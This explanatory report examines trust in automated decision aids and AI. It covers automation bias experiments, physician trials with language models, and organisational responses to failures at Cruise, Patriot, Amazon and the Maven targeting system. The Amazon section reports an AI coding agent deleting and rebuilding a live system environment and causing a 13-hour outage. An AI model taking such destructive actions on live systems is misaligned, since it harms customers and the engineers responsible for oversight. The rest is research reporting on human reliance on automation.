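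This link is much closer than the one Patton and Wickens found between trust and use, which was weak, perhaps because a trust rating alone leaves out self-confidence. But the model also accounted for each operator's standing bias towards automatic or manual control, which matched their general attitude to automation, so the published percentages don't show how much the comparison between trust and self-confidence explains by itself.

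Operators also seem to be biased towards manual control. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) found that operators took over by hand when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to the automation, even when continuing by hand led to a catastrophic failure. Switching on the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort doesn't explain their persistence.

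Some operators may not compare the two options. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* notes that people sometimes don't realise they have a choice, or knowingly pick the option with the worse expected result.

### Automation bias and complacency

An operator who keeps using an aid still has to decide how carefully to check it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it, or to do nothing because the system gave no prompt. It can lead a radiologist to follow an aid's wrong diagnosis, which is an error of commission, or to overlook a tumour because the aid didn't flag it, which is an error of omission. Complacency, which is closely related, means monitoring a system too little because it usually works.

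Complacency is most common when people have other tasks to do, since checking the system takes attention away from those tasks. But a lighter workload doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making them write down the readings may not help, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

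*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports experiments on automation bias in a simulated spacecraft. In the first, 56 engineering students looked after a life-support system that occasionally broke down. They had to identify each fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

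A quarter of the students worked without an aid. The others had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and for some students it also recommended actions or carried them out once the student agreed. The researchers warned everyone with an aid that it was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and misdiagnosed the next one.

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one identified the same fault correctly. The three versions of the aid didn't differ significantly in how many students they misled.

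Even so, the students with an aid did better overall. They correctly identified almost all of the earlier faults and about 98% of all 19, compared with about 91% on both measures for the manual group. They also reported a lower workload, and those with the most automated version immediately became better at remembering to record the carbon dioxide level. Relying on the aid was therefore reasonable, but it left many of them unprepared for the one case in which it was wrong. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the one error does.

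### Checking without noticing

Of the 18 students who missed the error, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so a failure to check doesn't explain most of the misses. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who missed it read at their normal speed.

Manzey and colleagues investigated this in a second experiment with 88 students, using only the most automated aid. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and asked what the student had seen. An earlier report of the same experiment, *Misuse of automation* by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, adds that every student had first passed a test of finding faults by hand, so lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the errors.

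Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped some of the necessary checks. Another four had opened all the readings but couldn't correctly recall them, and three of these said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Only one student knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't clearly say why.

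Eleven people are too few to establish how common each cause is. Still, the result is a problem for any hospital that uses computer logs to judge how vigilant its radiologists are. A log can record that a radiologist opened a scan before accepting the aid's reading, but not whether she paid attention to the scan.

### The cost of checking

If an aid is wrong on one case in 50 and each check takes three minutes, an operator who checks everything spends two and a half hours for each error she finds, or five hours if she misses half the errors. If she stops checking, she probably won't notice any bad effects for some time. Manzey and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, in which good results raise trust, trust reduces checking, and the lack of bad consequences encourages the operator to check even less.

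People check less when checking is hardest. In the first experiment, students looked at 97.6% of the necessary information for faults they could verify with two readings, but 91.1% for the most complex faults, which also required them to test the system's response. Students with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip these extra tests. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

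Expertise makes checking easier but protects only partially. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
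|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so they overstate how much accuracy the radiologists lost by having the aid. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misread most of the mammograms for which the aid was wrong.

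Lee and Moray's rule implies that expertise should also make people quicker to overrule an aid, because it raises their self-confidence. This helps only when the aid is wrong, and the national security professionals in the study by Logg and colleagues did worse because they ignored good advice.

It is unclear whether time pressure makes people rely more on an aid. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* found that hurrying made people's decisions worse, and that an aid could reduce the damage only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, and they often made too little use of a reliable aid even when they were short of time.

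### When manual skill has faded

An operator who abandons an aid has to do the work herself, possibly with little recent practice. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator may in effect become inexperienced after a long time monitoring automation. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need.

Operators usually take over from an automated system because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They may also lack a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one. Someone who takes over in an emergency can't do that.

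Self-confidence may not fall along with skill. Suppose the first radiologist used to be right on 85% of scans, but after years with the aid she would be right on only 76% without it. If she still rates herself at 0.85, she will stop using an aid that she trusts at 0.82, and her patients will be worse off. A colleague who knows that his skill has declined will keep using the aid, and may do so even if it gets worse, because he has no good alternative.

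These studies provide modest experimental evidence of skill loss. Manzey and colleagues took the aid away for the last part of their first experiment. Students whose aid had left the repairs to them kept the oxygen level in range better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had done everything did slightly worse than at the start. None of the groups became worse at diagnosing faults, perhaps because they had kept checking the aid's diagnoses. However, they had used the aid for only two hours, and Manzey and colleagues note that the effect could be larger over months or years.

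Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) warns that people who routinely defer to AI may lose the ability to reason independently, and that nobody will notice the loss until they have to work without AI. This is plausible, but the experiments it describes didn't measure skill over time.

### Generative AI and professionals who know that it errs

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. These figures are self-reported and don't show how often a check finds an error.

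A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested how well doctors who had learned about these errors could catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 physicians had 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

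Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. It also didn't compare trained physicians with untrained ones, so the training may have helped, but not enough.

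A trial with a newer model suggests that doctors can do better if they know which cases to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a colour-coded accuracy rating for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The trial can't separate the effect of the overall accuracy figure from that of the case-by-case ratings.

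Larger experiments with the general public show how often people accept wrong answers. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people logic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. They let most participants consult a chatbot, which they had secretly set to give confident wrong answers to some of the puzzles. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

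*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people in the first study who opened the chatbot followed its advice over 90% of the time when it was correct and about 80% of the time when it was wrong. They solved 71% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong, compared with 46% for people without it. A 30-second limit in the second study lowered accuracy overall, but people relied heavily on the chatbot with or without the limit.

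At the rates in the first study, a chatbot would improve people's scores if it were right on more than about 38% of the puzzles. People could therefore accept many wrong answers and still do better than before, which gives them little reason to change their habits. The threshold would be much higher for professionals doing work they are good at. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it gave them wrong answers. If they credit themselves with its successes, they may overestimate how well they would do without it.

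People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to accept its errors, while those who enjoyed thinking problems through were less likely to. Wharton Executive Education notes that an organisation's keenest users may therefore be the least likely to question an AI's output.

Courts have publicly disciplined several lawyers for filing documents written by AI. Yet *Despite Penalties, Lawyers Can't Stop Using AI* (Posch, 2026) relays reporting by the US broadcaster NPR that this isn't deterring many others. The Irish Times' *We should be getting better at AI by now* (2026) also points to the scale of AI blunders in the first half of 2026, including legal fines. But the number of blunders can rise because more people use AI, even if each user is more careful. To learn whether the penalties work, researchers would need to know what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors.

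### Does a failure cure over-reliance?

The lawyers had mostly heard about other people's failures, but the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested what happens when people experience one themselves. For half of the students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault. Anyone who followed the diagnosis could see it was wrong, because the warning light stayed red after the repair. The aid then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before misdiagnosing another. The other students had the same run of correct diagnoses but no early failure.

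| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Followed the final error: no earlier failure | Followed the final error: earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Overall, students who had seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow it when it was wrong again. All the students had heard the same warning that it was imperfect, so seeing a failure discouraged them from following wrong advice more than the warning alone did.

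Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its starting level, but checking stayed high throughout the two-hour session. Students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the necessary information, compared with 92.0% for the others. Operators surveyed after an incident could therefore report as much trust as before while still checking more carefully.

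It is less clear how long the protection lasts. Almost all of the difference in errors comes from the groups that saw only five correct diagnoses. After 20 correct diagnoses, two of the 22 students who had seen an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with three of the 22 who had not. These numbers are too small to show whether the protection had faded.

The experiment also doesn't settle whether a long period of reliable service makes people careless. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) attributes some over-reliance to automation working well for a long time before its first failure. In the experiment, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than those who had seen five, but 20 cases in two hours is very little compared with years of daily use.

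Repeated failures don't fully eliminate over-reliance either. In the third study by Shaw and Nave, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong advice, though they rejected 42% of it, compared with 20% for the other participants. The study can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

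Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. Lee and Moray's rule implies that the most self-confident operators would be the first to switch it off.

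## What organisations do after a public failure

An operator who loses trust in a system can often overrule it or sometimes switch it off. After a public failure, her employer or a regulator may decide for everyone whether to withdraw the system, restrict it or keep using it. The amount of harm does not reliably predict that decision. A robotaxi company lost its permits after one of its cars badly injured a woman, while the US military made a long-term commitment to a targeting system nine days after a missile strike hit a school.

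### Withdrawal: Cruise's driverless cars

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had shown it video of the first impact but not of the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but two days after the suspension it stopped running driverless cars anywhere in the country.

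The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024. The firm found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to regulators over a poor internet connection, and that staff who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise paid for the investigation, which is a reason to treat the findings with caution. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

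The software fault was easier to fix. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and updated how they responded to a collision. The update addressed the first of the regulator's complaints, at least for this type of crash, but not the second. A regulator depends on a company to report what its cars do, so it can't judge whether a repair has worked if it doubts the company's reports.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites Cruise as an example of how a single incident can change the public's view of a technology, and notes that the incident ended the company's San Francisco service. The whole business ended for other reasons as well. When GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, 14 months after the crash, it cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by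 then.

Stopping the service caused the public little inconvenience, because passengers could take an ordinary taxi or a robotaxi from Waymo, a rival. California had withdrawn only one company's cars, and Waymo kept its permits.

### Restriction: the Patriot batteries

Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them automatically or with an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as a missile that homes in on radars, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

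The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes of the Tornado's loss. The criteria for recognising this type of missile were too broad. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had limited contact with other units. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general rather than spotting false alarms.

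A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot in January 2005. It judged the system a substantial success against ballistic missiles, but found its largely automatic operation poorly suited to a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Iraq fired few missiles, of which Patriot engaged nine.

There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, so even a very low error rate would have been dangerous. If Patriot had misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, there would have been about four false alarms in addition to the nine real missiles, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been false.

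The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's main actions. It did not recommend withdrawing Patriot, presumably because there was no manual replacement for it. A ballistic missile leaves its targets a few minutes at most to respond, and no crew could aim an interceptor at it by hand. Commanders could, however, require more human judgement before Patriot fired at something that might be an aircraft.

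Adding human control doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. Bainbridge's warning about long periods of monitoring applies here too. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operators need much better training before they can supervise automation effectively. An operator who has a minute to decide, and whose only information comes from the system she is supposed to check, may approve its mistake.

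### Compulsory sign-off at Amazon

Software companies can restrict an AI tool by requiring a second person to approve its work. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, change a live system in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt the system's environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption to a service that customers use to track their costs.

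Amazon denied that the AI was at fault and called this user error. It said that an engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have, that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that the interruption affected one service in one region. But it also introduced compulsory peer review for access to live systems, which would limit what either an AI or a careless engineer could do.

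In March, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, after a series of outages in its shopping business. Amazon disputed parts of the report, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved code written by AI. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

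A sign-off rule is attractive because the company keeps most of the tool's benefits and someone is clearly responsible for each change. How many errors it prevents depends on how long reviewers spend on each change. Suppose a team makes 1,000 AI-assisted changes a month and ten of them contain a serious fault. Reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each change will need 333 hours and might catch seven of the faults. Busy reviewers who spend five minutes on each will need 83 hours and might catch only two, but the company's records will show 1,000 approvals in both cases.

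Reviewers may also miss faults even when they aren't rushed. Some students in the spacecraft experiment opened all the right readings and still missed the fault. Making people responsible gives them a reason to check, but it doesn't give them the time or make errors easier to see. American lawyers already have to sign their court filings and answer for what they contain, yet some still file AI-generated errors.

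### Continued use: Maven and the Minab school

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main AI-enabled targeting platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. AI models label possible targets, and the software can suggest which aircraft or missile to use. An operator can then order the strike from the same screen.

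The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven system helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. One strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab.

Reported death tolls from the Minab strike differ. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 156 civilians killed, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Egypt Independent.

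#### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of the base. A visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) showed that a fence had separated the two between 2013 and 2016.

According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, at least one American analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

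There were later chances to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Pentagon had built these warnings into its target-development platform. If the sources are right, people overrode a correct software warning, which is the opposite of following a machine too readily.

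Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the Pentagon's internal review, also described over-reliance. They said, according to EconoTimes, that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

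#### The dispute over AI's part

Others deny that AI was to blame. In March, Albergotti cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. They said the base was probably on a list the military had compiled over decades, and that AI mainly helps find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since comparing old and new satellite images or doing a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

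Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Futurism reports that officials told The New York Times that bombing the school was ultimately "human error", regardless of how the military had selected the target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

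Much of this is compatible with Bloomberg's account. An old database entry can cause an error, and over-reliance can be why nobody caught it. A person can also make the final decision and still rely too much on a recommendation. The accounts do conflict over whether Maven changed the outcome. If planners had worked from the same database without Maven, they might have hit the school anyway. But they could not have struck nearly as many targets in a day, so they would have had more time to look at each one.

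Faster targeting can lead to more wrong strikes each day even if the software adds no errors of its own. Suppose five in every 1,000 database entries are dangerously out of date. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit one wrong target every two days, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit five a day. Spending an hour checking each of the 1,000 targets would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that many past civilian casualties came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this type of error.

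Both sides rely mostly on anonymous sources, who may want to protect a programme or a command. Bloomberg's sources took part in the review, so their account deserves more weight than Albergotti's early reporting, but nobody outside the government can check it against the review's findings.

#### An inquiry without published findings

The Pentagon has published no findings from its inquiry into the Iran school strike. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, and that the later delay was due to a need to examine failures going back years. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that month that members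 of Congress were pressing for the findings to be released.

In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and O'Connor found the report still unreleased on 26 November.

The secrecy makes it harder for Maven's users, who number about 80,000 by CSIS's estimate, to decide what to trust. If the main cause was the old database, they should doubt every target that comes from it, including those that people selected by hand, but they have less reason to doubt Maven's labelling of vehicles in a live video. If the main cause was the way Maven ranks or presents targets, they should also doubt targets with up-to-date records. Without the findings, some users will probably distrust too much of the system and others too little.

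#### The decision to make Maven permanent

On 9 March, nine days after the strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote a memo making Maven a "programme of record", according to CSIS. That status means a programme is formally approved and has its own place in the Pentagon's budget, which signals a long-term commitment. The Pentagon then asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget.

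The memo was probably not a response to the strike. Feinberg justified it by saying the armed forces needed to integrate AI more deeply, and officials had presumably been preparing such a large decision for some time. But according to Egypt Independent's sources, evidence was already emerging inside the Pentagon about a week after the strike that the military had hit the school because of outdated intelligence. Officials therefore either did not connect the strike with Maven or did not see it as a reason to wait.

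*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that when civilians are gravely harmed, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause the system involved, commission an independent audit or account publicly for what happened. It adds that Maven, the Pentagon's AI system, supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

Nobody outside the military can calculate how often Maven strikes hit the wrong target, because the number of wrong targets isn't public. The public count of 13,500 strikes, with one disaster among them, therefore doesn't establish that the rate is low. Lewis told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its operations can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

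Some of the proposed remedies involve more automation. Targeting experts cited by The Decoder suggest checking targets automatically against public sources such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This would address the stale data, but it would help less if planners ignored the new warnings as they reportedly ignored the old ones. Palantir has also begun to emphasise civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Lewis said militaries don't get such features because they rarely ask for them.

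### Tool, data or people

An organisation that blames the tool has to explain why it still uses that tool. If it blames the data or the staff, it can update a database or retrain people and keep the tool. Managers therefore have an incentive to blame human error if they want to keep the system, or the software if they want to protect their staff.

Amazon and the officials who spoke about Minab both blamed human error. That may be accurate, but the term fits almost any failure of a decision aid, because a decision aid by definition leaves the decision to a person, and it does little to explain why the person went wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator often takes the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had limited control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

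It is more useful to divide blame by asking what change would have prevented the harm. A current database entry would have kept the Minab school off the list. A rule against striking a target until someone has re-verified old intelligence might also have done so. Better image recognition would have helped only if someone had applied it to the site. Similarly, the Tornado might have survived if Patriot had used narrower criteria for recognising missiles, or if its crew had been in better contact with other units. A failure can have several such causes, and the others can still do harm after one is fixed.

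Cruise could blame the human driver who first hit the pedestrian, but that driver did not cause the dragging. Because Cruise's cars had no operators, only the software and the company itself were left to blame, and the regulator found fault with both.

### Liability and the power to stop

Legal penalties seem to have played a small part in Cruise's withdrawal, and they did far less damage than the loss of its permits. The company paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, $500,000 in a criminal case and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, all for failing to report the crash fully or truthfully. Together, the penalties were a tiny fraction of what GM had spent on the business.

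Victims of a military error have much less legal power. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, according to O'Connor, who compares the two disasters. Some of the victims' families sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because US law bars suits over wartime combat. The United States later agreed to compensate the families in a settlement with Iran.

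Families from Minab would probably face the same obstacle. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes, but its finding can't force the Pentagon to pay damages or stop using Maven. So neither Palantir nor the military faces the kind of legal cost that might push a private company to withdraw a product.

The most important difference may be who can order the system out of use. California's regulator had no stake in Cruise's success and could suspend its permits in a day. The Pentagon controls the inquiry into Minab, uses Maven, the system under suspicion, and decides whether to keep it. Congress could cut Maven's funding, but its members have had to ask for the findings they need to judge it.

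### The cost of going back

Organisations can withdraw a system more easily when people can still do the work another way. CSIS cites an assessment of military exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If the military switched Maven off, it would have to add many more staff or process far fewer targets.

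An organisation that wants to stop using an automated system may not be able to find people to do the work instead. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon programme that produced Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, according to The Decoder. By 2017, he could hardly find people to fill the posts. Bainbridge described a similar loss of skill in individual operators. The longer an organisation relies on a system, the harder it becomes to stop using it, even if the system gets no better.

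However, a comparison of staff numbers leaves out the real alternative of choosing fewer targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that military leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If many of the extra strikes achieved little, the productivity figures overstate what would be lost by slowing down to check each target.

The Pentagon has shown that it will accept some disruption to Maven for other reasons. The system used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to summarise documents and look for patterns. In a contract dispute in early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which required Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their work for the department, and Anthropic challenged the decision in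 court. A senior Pentagon official quoted by CSIS said that replacing the model on classified networks would take a lot of work, but this did not stop the Pentagon from requiring its removal.

An organisation may also choose to restrict a system because it would lose too much by withdrawing it. Patriot's users could not do without its missile defence, and Amazon would have lost whatever time its coding tools save. Both stood to lose less by adding human control, although this creates extra work for operators and reviewers, who may not have time for it.

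### Tools dropped without a failure

Most tools that organisations abandon never appear in the news. Hospital technology chiefs reported in November 2026 that they had dropped many tools because few people used them or because another product did the same job. A hospital might, for example, cancel a separate transcription tool once its records system includes one, without holding an inquiry or blaming anyone. A tool can also become a burden even if no dramatic error occurs, as Epic's sepsis model did when its alerts became too frequent for nurses in Michigan.

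Low use can result from an earlier failure. Suppose an aid misreads a scan in January and half of the radiologists quietly stop opening it. In December, the hospital reviews its contracts, sees that few people use the aid and cancels it. The official reason is low use, but the cause may be an error that managers never investigated. If the aid was still more accurate than the radiologists, cancelling it extends the disuse to all of them.

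Usage logs can help a hospital tell whether staff use a decision aid less because it is redundant or because they lost trust in it after an error. Redundancy is more likely if use fell gradually after staff got a competing product. If use fell sharply in the week after an error, the hospital should check the aid's current accuracy before cancelling the contract.

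## How practice divides between teams

An organisation that keeps a decision aid after an error usually has one policy for using it, but its teams may not all follow that policy the same way. Practice is fragmented when teams use the same system differently for the same kind of case. For example, one ward might check every sepsis alert while another silences most of them.

Field studies have found that people use automated tools unevenly in hospitals, courts, police work and railway control rooms. None of the studies described here took place after a failure that everyone noticed, so they show how much practice can vary without one. We have to rely on arithmetic and the laboratory results to judge how much more a failure might make practice vary.

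### How luck divides teams

Suppose 20 teams use an aid that errs in 5% of cases, and each team has handled 30 cases. The chance that a team has seen no errors is 0.95^30, or about 0.21. About four teams will therefore have seen none, and about four others will have seen three or more.

The table applies the Beta-Bernoulli rule to these teams, assuming that each team initially expected the aid to be right 95% of the time and gave that expectation as much weight as ten past cases. The last column adds one serious error that all 20 teams hear about and count as if it were their own.

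| Errors seen in 30 cases | Number of teams | Estimated accuracy before the serious error | Estimated accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 99% | 96% |
| 1 | 7 | 96% | 94% |
| 2 | 5 | 94% | 91% |
| 3 or more | 4 | 91% or less | 89% or less |

If every team expects to be right in 93% of cases by hand, the four unluckiest teams already have a reason to stop using the aid. After the serious error, the five teams that had seen two errors also have a reason to stop. All 20 teams applied the same rule to the same system, but nine now work by hand and eleven keep the aid. The nine have given up an aid that is still right 95% of the time, which is more often than they expect to be right by hand.

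Luck matters less as teams see more cases. After 300 cases, about two-thirds of the teams would have seen an error rate between 4% and 6%. But a team that stops using the system after 30 cases has only those 30 to judge it by.

Teams also have to notice the errors. If they notice only half, about nine of the 20 teams will think they have seen none. The teams that check least may therefore have the highest opinion of the aid.

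### Leaders and stories

Sometimes a whole team's choice depends on one person's luck. A team leader who has used the aid on six cases has a 26% chance of having seen at least one error, and one error is enough to lower her estimate to 91%. If leaders judged only by their own cases, about five of the 20 teams would go back to manual work, whatever their other members had seen.

Stories from colleagues can also spread distrust if, like news reports, they cover errors but leave out successes. Suppose a team that has seen no errors hears only about three errors from the team next door. Its estimate of the system's accuracy falls from 99% to 92%, which is low enough to make it stop using the system. If it had also heard about the other team's 27 successes, its estimate would be 95%, which is correct.

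The teams in these examples differ only in what they have seen or heard. Real teams also differ in their work, their supervision and the time they have.

### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they watched radiologists work on more than 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews.

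Each department had its own AI tool, for lung cancer, breast cancer or children's bone age. The radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the tool's result, which differed from theirs in most cases. None of the tools explained its results.

The lung specialists usually investigated when their reading differed from the tool's. They zoomed in on the spot the tool had marked, changed the contrast, scrolled through neighbouring slices of the CT scan and compared it with older scans. One radiologist found that the tool had marked three possible nodules he had not flagged. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

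The breast specialists mostly dismissed the tool's marks after a quick look. They each assessed over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. The tool often marked scars or calcium deposits that they had already judged harmless, and one radiologist called it "just another step for me to do".

The bone-age specialists compared an X-ray of a child's hand with standard images for ages one year apart. Their tool gave more precise ages, such as 11 years and 8 months, but they couldn't tell how it had reached them. When they disagreed with it, they could only look at the same images again, and they rarely changed their minds. Yet in over 95% of cases in published tests, the tool had agreed with radiologists on whether a child's bone age was normal.

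Attitudes to AI were similar in all three departments, and junior and senior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to investigate a result if the tool makes them less uncertain, if they have time, and if their images are detailed enough for them to learn something new from a closer look.

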